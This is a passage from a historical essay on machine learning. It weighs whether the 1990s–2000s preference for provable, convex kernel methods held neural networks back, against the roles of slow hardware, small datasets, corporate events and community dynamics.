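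In 2023 Ben Adlam and colleagues at Google ran kernel regression with such kernels on up to five million images, using many machines. They reached 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a record for a pure kernel method, after adding altered copies of the images to make the dataset twenty times larger, a million images in all. Ordinary convolutional networks had passed 95% in the mid-2010s with far less computation. More data and a better kernel had brought the accuracy of fixed features close to that of the networks of 2012, but not to that of later ones.

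### Kernels that learn features

Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Mikhail Belkin and two colleagues took a different approach in a 2024 article in *Science*. Their recursive feature machine is a kernel method that learns which directions in the input matter, without backpropagation. It uses a version of the Laplacian kernel with an adjustable matrix $M$,

$$K_M(x,z) = e^{-\sqrt{(x-z)^{\top}M(x-z)}/\sigma},$$

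and repeats three steps a few times, starting with the ordinary distance:

1. Fit a function $f$ to the training data by kernel regression with the current $M$.
2. Calculate the gradient of $f$ with respect to the input at each training example.
3. Set $M$ to the average of $\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}$ over the examples.

If the fitted function is $3x_1$ and ignores a second input $x_2$, every gradient is $(3,0)$. The new $M$ then has a 9 for the first input and zeros everywhere else. In the next round, two examples that differ only in $x_2$ count as identical. Each fit is a convex problem with an exact solution, but no theorem guarantees that the rounds together lead to the best $M$.

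On 121 small tabular datasets, recursive feature machines averaged about 85% accuracy, against about 84% for the same kernel without the learned matrix and 82% for random forests, which combine many decision trees. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also found that the first-layer weights of trained networks emphasise much the same directions as $M$. In other experiments, the method learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Its accuracy stayed at the level of guessing for a long time and then rose suddenly, as sometimes happens with neural networks.

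The basic method uses the same $M$ for all inputs, so it could learn to ignore the corner of a photograph but not the background around a moving object. For images it also needs a convolutional layout, and it has not displaced networks for images or language.

The recursive feature machine has done better on tabular data. xRFM, a 2025 version by Daniel Beaglehole and colleagues, divides the data with a decision tree and fits a separate recursive feature machine to each part, which keeps the kernel matrices small. In a comparison with 31 other methods, it had the best overall results on 100 regression datasets and was competitive with the best methods on 200 classification datasets.

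Fixed kernels remain a good choice when examples are scarce. In 2019 Arora and colleagues trained SVMs with neural tangent kernels on small tabular datasets, and the SVMs beat both random forests and the corresponding networks. When trained on 10 to 640 images from CIFAR-10, a convolutional tangent kernel beat a 34-layer network by one to three points. Gaussian processes, which also use a kernel, are common where each new example requires an expensive experiment, because they estimate the uncertainty of every prediction. In a table of blood pressures or house prices, people have already chosen meaningful columns, so a hidden layer has less to learn than it does from the pixels of a photograph.

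## Did the preference for provable methods hold neural networks back?

The network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 was mostly a larger version of designs from the 1990s. Yann LeCun has long argued that machine learning researchers gave up on such networks for over a decade because they could not prove that training would succeed. If he is right, the preference for provable methods must have been common, and it must have held networks back more than small datasets and slow computers did.

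### How common was the preference?

In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman wrote about his experience of refereeing papers for NIPS. He was struck by the growing emphasis on mathematical theory, which he did not think machine learning depended on. He could list very few useful theories, and suggested that complex data are hard to describe with a reasonable mathematical model. This was one referee's impression, and he gave no counts. Breiman also called the neural network trained by backpropagation the "current panacea", so the emphasis on theory was growing while networks were still popular. Some of the theory was about networks, including Bartlett's theorem on small weights, presented at NIPS in 1996.

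Simard and colleagues reported that, for 2000, the organisers of NIPS had found a negative correlation between acceptance and the words "neural networks" in a paper's title. The correlation was positive for SVMs, Bayesian networks and variational methods. The report is second-hand and gives no figures, but one of its three authors was John Platt, who invented the SMO algorithm for training SVMs, so it was not just a complaint from researchers whose methods had lost favour. Reviewers may have been prejudiced against networks, or the strongest researchers may already have moved to other methods, so that the remaining papers on networks were weaker.

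A preference for convexity alone doesn't explain the list of favoured topics. Variational methods replace a probability calculation that would take too long with a search for the best approximation of a simpler kind, and this search usually has local optima. So does training a Bayesian network when some of its variables are never observed. But researchers could derive these methods, like the SVM, from stated assumptions. Tom Mitchell, in *Machine Learning*, a 2026 podcast series on the history of the field, recalls that speakers took care to say they worked on "principled Bayesian methods". The preference was therefore broader and looser than a demand for an optimisation guarantee.

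By 2002 the kernel community numbered several thousand researchers and engineers. It had a yearly workshop at NIPS and a regular section in the new *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. This shows that the subject attracted people quickly, but not that they excluded other researchers.

Teaching changed as well. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in a 2016 addition to the online notes *Neural Nets, Connectionism, Perceptrons, etc* (2001), remembers neural networks "virtually disappearing" from the NIPS proceedings. Shalizi felt "very retro" for including them in a data mining course in 2008, and dropped them the next year. This is only one course, but it suggests how a method can stay out of favour after the reasons for avoiding it have gone, because students who never learn it will not submit papers on it or know how to review them.

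In *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, a selection of his 2014 answers published by FastML, LeCun says that papers on convolutional networks were very hard to publish at NIPS until about 2007. That year, he told Mitchell, NIPS refused to host a workshop on deep learning. He, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were using that new name because "neural net" had become a subject of mockery. They held a "pirate workshop" anyway, with money from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, and hundreds of people came. After that, LeCun says, enough people were interested in networks that a paper on them could reach reviewers who knew something about the subject.

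Neural network papers were never completely excluded, however. LeCun's slides from 2007 list an error of 0.39% on MNIST for a convolutional network, from a 2006 NIPS paper by Ranzato and others.

### Two bets at Bell Laboratories

In 1995 Vapnik made two bets with Larry Jackel, who headed the department where Vapnik and LeCun worked. Hinton showed students the document recording the bets in a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, and explained the terms.

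Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory, with conditions and bounds, explaining why large networks trained by backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that they would not, but added that he would still win if he worked it out himself. In the other bet, Vapnik predicted that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

Hinton judges that both men were wrong. Jackel might have pointed to the conditions and bounds Bartlett had published by 1998, but the bounds were far too loose to explain why real networks did well. In 2026, *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, still describes accounts of how training produces capable systems as rudimentary, though it credits the theory with scaling laws, which are regularities in how performance improves as networks and their training grow. Vapnik lost the other bet more plainly. Banks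 were using Bell Laboratories' networks to read cheques, and in 2003 Simard and colleagues set a record on MNIST with a neural network.

The wording of the first bet assumes that large networks worked well on large datasets. The two men disagreed about whether anyone would explain why. At least in this department, people doubted networks despite knowing how well they performed.

### LeCun's charge

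At a NIPS workshop in 2007, in the talk that included the two-weight network, LeCun told the audience that their community was suffering from "an acute convexivitis epidemic". He said researchers treated convexity as a virtue in any new model, though it was often a limitation. To get it, they accepted enormous models or solvers whose running time grew like $n^2$ or $n^3$. He added that theory had hardly moved beyond convex models, much as control theory had hardly moved beyond linear systems.

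LeCun borrowed from Hinton a list of attitudes to hard tasks such as vision. Defeatists give up on a general method and engineer the preprocessing or the kernel for each task. Those in denial answer that kernel machines can approximate anything and that VC bounds guarantee generalisation, so nothing more is needed. LeCun thought the field swung between these two attitudes. He recommended optimism, which meant looking for models that could learn as many tasks as possible with as little task-specific knowledge as possible.

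One of LeCun's slides reads, "When empirical evidence and theory disagree, the theory is wrong." This is careless as a remark about theorems, because a bound that limits an error rate to 13,600% remains true when the measured rate is 1%. The experiments instead refuted an inference that some people drew from the theory, that a method without a guarantee would not work. LeCun still urged his audience to look hard for guarantees and to let theory expand their creativity.

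LeCun made the charge more sharply ten years later. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he claimed that a demand for theory led the field to abandon networks "for over 10 years", despite ample evidence that they worked. He compared people who kept to convex methods they could analyse to someone who searches for lost car keys under the street light, despite having lost them elsewhere. His estimate of the time is about right for NIPS, since Simard and colleagues wrote in 2003 that networks had been out of favour for five years, and the recovery LeCun describes began in 2007 or 2008.

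### The case for rigour

LeCun was replying to Ali Rahimi of Google, who had just accepted a prize with Benjamin Recht for their random features paper. The paper was presented at the same 2007 conference where LeCun made his complaint. Rahimi caused the argument by saying, "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He argued that practitioners relied on more and more tricks that worked without anyone knowing why. He thought this might be acceptable for sharing photographs, but not for systems that affect health care or elections.

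Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) points out that alchemists did make useful discoveries. Its author, who teaches cryptography, often says that cryptography was also alchemy until Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman gave it a theory. LeCun argued that the telescope came before the theory of optics, and the steam engine before thermodynamics, because theorists rarely take up a complicated phenomenon until it has become practically important. He called the alchemy comparison insulting and, worse, dangerous. He also criticised the prizewinning paper by listing "1957-style random feature methods" among the things people had wasted their time on.

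Rahimi and LeCun were partly addressing different questions, so one can agree with Rahimi about the present and with LeCun about the 1990s. Rahimi asked for simple experiments and simple theorems to explain the techniques people already used. LeCun blamed the lost decade on the attitude that people should stop using a technique until they had a proof, which Rahimi did not advocate.

KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* reports that Vapnik told a conference in Berlin in 2015 that ideas come either from God, who is clever, or from the devil, who is not, and that in his career the devil had always appeared as brute force. He acknowledged that deep learning solved practical problems, but thought that both it and big data had a flavour of brute force. Both he and Nathan Intrator of Tel Aviv University remarked that a baby does not need billions of labelled examples. Vapnik compared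 the study of machine learning to building a Stradivarius and practical engineering to playing the violin, which a musician can do beautifully without being able to say how the instrument works.

This complaint is separate from the lack of a guarantee. Vapnik's theory had always been about how much one can learn from few examples, and a method that needed a million photographs did not address that problem, however low its error. By 2015 the objection could no longer hold networks back, but it shows that a leading theorist had reasons to dislike them that better results would not have removed.

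### How good was the evidence for networks?

LeCun's charge depends on there having been "ample" evidence before 2007, and the best of that evidence was commercial. The cheque reader that NCR put on the market in 1996 used a convolutional network, and according to FastML, LeCun called it the first commercially viable one. To read a whole amount, the system had to work out where each handwritten character ended and the next began. It proposed many ways of dividing up the writing, scored the pieces with the network and searched for the most plausible combination. LeCun and his colleagues had found a way to train all of this together, using amounts that people had transcribed without marking the position of each digit. Hinton says in his lecture that companies also used neural networks to detect credit card fraud throughout the years when machine learning researchers ignored such networks.

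A sceptic could answer that handwriting was a special case, as statisticians were already arguing in 1994. They said that written digits are a small class of nearly one-dimensional shapes with unusually large training sets, so success on them is weak evidence that a method can recognise objects in any light and from any angle.

Even on digits, the lead of networks was less clear than LeCun remembers. In the 2014 answers he says convolutional networks "were always the record holder on MNIST", but a virtual SVM held the best published result, narrowly ahead of the boosted committee of networks, until Simard and colleagues set their record in 2003.

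The evidence was weaker still in computer vision, by LeCun's own account. He told the Reddit audience that, apart from faces and handwriting, convolutional networks did "OK but not great" on the standard tests, largely because the training sets were small. They took over once ImageNet appeared and researchers had learned to train very large networks on graphics chips. "In the end people are swayed by results", he concluded. This is hard to reconcile with his claim three years later that the evidence had been there all along and people had refused to look at it.

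### Slow computers and small datasets

In his lecture, Hinton argues that practical limits were almost entirely to blame for holding neural networks back. He says computers in the 1990s were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. The figure for data is plausible. ImageNet has 1.2 million training photographs, about 160 times as many examples as the postal digits and 20 times as many as MNIST. If computer speed doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold increase takes 15 years. By this rough estimate, a researcher who gave up on networks in 1997 because they took too long would have been right until about 2012.

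If Hinton is correct, an SVM was also a good choice for many people. In his lecture, he distinguishes tasks with few inputs, much noise and little structure from tasks such as vision and speech, where noise is a minor problem and the structure is too complicated for a simple model. For the first kind, he still advised his students in 2012 to consider an SVM or a Gaussian process. Most shared datasets in the 1990s were small, and many were of this first kind.

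The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, also emphasises that backpropagation needed vast amounts of computing power and training data, and finds that networks stayed marginal until the 2010s despite a surge of interest in the mid-1990s. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) likewise connects the revival with massive data and faster computers. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker called this kind of explanation the "hardware lottery", in which an idea wins because it suits the available machines. Neural networks benefited in this way from chips designed for video games.

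The choice of tests can also make a popular method more popular. Ravit Dotan and Smitha Milli argued in 2020 that once a type of model becomes popular, researchers begin to evaluate all models under conditions that suit it. Their example was deep learning, which suits large datasets and powerful computers. The same effect would have helped the SVM in the 1990s, when a typical comparison used a few thousand examples and ran on a workstation.

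But shared tests also limited how long a preference for theorems could last. The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson trace the field's reliance on these tests to the late 1980s, when funding had dried up and the US government began to reward measurable accuracy on set tasks. *How we became instrumentalists (Again)*, a historical essay, traces a culture that valued prediction above all else, from the 1950s onwards, in applied statistics, pattern recognition and database research. People in that tradition had no reason to care whether a training problem was convex, and most other researchers had no reason to either once a network had won a large public competition by ten percentage points.

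### A reputation for black magic

Many researchers avoided neural networks because they seemed to require a knack. *A Personal Revisitation of Neural Nets*, an essay from Cambridge, calls their design "an art rather than a science" and says that a designer must rely on ingenuity and intuition. Simard and colleagues wrote that research had slowed because people thought good results took "arcane black magic". Hinton said in his lecture that SVMs needed less expertise than networks and gave repeatable results.

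Ease of use is difficult to separate from the preference for guarantees, since a convex problem is easy to use for the same reason that one can prove things about it. But only theorems would have satisfied people who wanted theorems, whereas simpler instructions and better software could have removed the need for a knack in training neural networks.

Simard and colleagues tried the second remedy. Their record network left out most of the usual tricks, such as weight decay and separate learning rates for different parts of the network. They suspected that researchers had invented some of these tricks only to cope with slow computers. They also thought engineers had ignored convolutional networks because the programs were so complicated to write, and they published a routine for catching programming errors. The routine changes each input and weight by a tiny amount and checks that the output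 moves as the calculated gradient predicts.

LeCun had faced a more personal version of the same suspicion, that only he could make neural networks work. One slide in the 2007 talk is headed "Only Yann can do it", followed by "NOT!", and cites Mike O'Neill, who had posted a neural network for reading digits on a website for programmers. Neither example changed many minds at the time. This may mean that ease of use was not the main obstacle, or only that an easy digit reader was of little interest by then.

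### Money, patents and a company break-up

Some of the delay came from AT&T's decision to split itself up in 1996, not from anyone's view of convexity. The split divided the group that had built the cheque reader. LeCun told Mitchell that the researchers stayed with AT&T, the engineers who turned their work into products went to Lucent, and NCR, which sold the machines, became a separate company. NCR also received the patents on convolutional networks, although nobody there knew what a convolutional network was. The patents expired in 2007.

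By then he had become head of a research department, and for about five years he worked mainly on DjVu, a format for compressing scanned documents. He returned to neural networks only in 2002. The chief developer of convolutional networks was therefore not working on them for much of the period in which the field is supposed to have abandoned them. He stopped partly because his colleagues had lost interest, so the preference for provable methods may have had an indirect effect, but the break-up would have ended the project anyway.

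Grants for AI research had been hard to get since the collapse of the expert systems boom. The shortage may explain why so few groups kept working on networks once they were out of fashion, but not why kernels did better, since research on both needed money in the same years. According to Haigh, the revival of networks took place largely outside the leading American AI departments, in Toronto, Montreal, New York and Lugano. The Canadian programme that Hinton led from the early 2000s supported a small community, and LeCun says it took about ten years to revive wider interest.

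### Fields that never asked for proofs

Comparing machine learning with neighbouring fields tests LeCun's charge better than relying on people's memories. If the demand for guarantees was the main obstacle, neural networks should have done well wherever people made no such demand. In his 2007 talk, LeCun named two such fields, speech and handwriting recognition, where researchers routinely used non-convex models because they worked better. Yet large neural networks did not take over speech recognition until after 2009, or computer vision until after 2012.

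LeCun's best story about prejudice concerns a paper his group submitted in 2011 to CVPR, the main computer vision conference. The paper described a convolutional network that labelled every pixel of a photograph with the kind of object it belonged to. The network matched or beat the best existing systems and ran fifty times faster than its closest rival. All three reviews were very negative. LeCun told Mitchell that the reviewers had hardly heard of the method and could not believe it worked so well, and that one asked why anyone would learn features that could be built in by hand.

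This is good evidence that a community can dismiss a strong result. But the reviewers LeCun describes trusted features that experts had designed over many years. They did not object that the training problem was non-convex or that the network lacked a bound. ICML, a machine learning conference, accepted the same paper, though LeCun had accused its community, or one very close to it, of convexivitis.

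Cardon and colleagues instead trace the hostility to symbolic AI, whose followers "mocked and ostracized" connectionists, as neural network researchers were often called. They compare about 106,000 publications on neural networks with about 66,000 on expert systems, logic programming and similar topics. Their search terms do not include SVMs or kernels, so the counts do not measure the 1990s rivalry between neural networks and kernel methods. Symbolic AI was in decline by then, but its earlier dominance had pushed neural network research out of most computer science departments, leaving connectionists with fewer allies when kernel methods arrived.

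Nello Cristianini, who wrote one of the first textbooks on SVMs with John Shawe-Taylor, applied Thomas Kuhn's idea of a paradigm shift to AI's turn towards data in 2012. In such a shift, a field replaces its assumptions and values along with its methods, so the two sides no longer agree on what counts as a good result. LeCun has come to describe the episode in similar terms. "Communities get into very deep local minima", he told Mitchell, adding that no one was to blame.

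### What more researchers might have found sooner

Even if progress depended mainly on computers and data, the shortage of people working on neural networks must have slowed it somewhat, probably by delaying improvements that needed no new hardware. Hinton says that deep networks of the 1990s started with weights that were too small, so the gradient shrank as it passed back through the layers. If each layer passes on a tenth of the gradient, the weights five layers back receive a hundred-thousandth of it and barely change. A graduate student with a workstation in 1998 could have tried better starting weights, or replaced the S-shaped function with one that is zero for negative inputs and a straight line for positive ones, both of which help.

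Nobody can say how much sooner a larger community would have put these together. The people who did work on networks also took a detour from 2006, when Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and others concentrated on training networks layer by layer without labels. LeCun now says they were surprised to find this unnecessary with the right units, proper normalisation and a few other tricks.

Work on kernels also helped neural networks. In 2014 LeCun was still giving advice he had credited to the SVM: enlarge a network until its accuracy stops improving, then "regularize the hell out of it". He and Vapnik had worked along the same corridor at Bell Laboratories, and LeCun was for a time Vapnik's manager.

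One can reasonably blame the preference for only a short delay in work on photographs. There was no ImageNet competition before 2010, and the people who collected the pictures and designed the graphics chips were not waiting for opinion at NIPS to change. Speech is a more likely case of lost time, because recordings were plentiful much earlier. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students went to Microsoft for a summer project on transcribing speech with neural networks. Haigh quotes the journalist Cade Metz as saying that within months they had matched a system the company had been developing for more than a decade.
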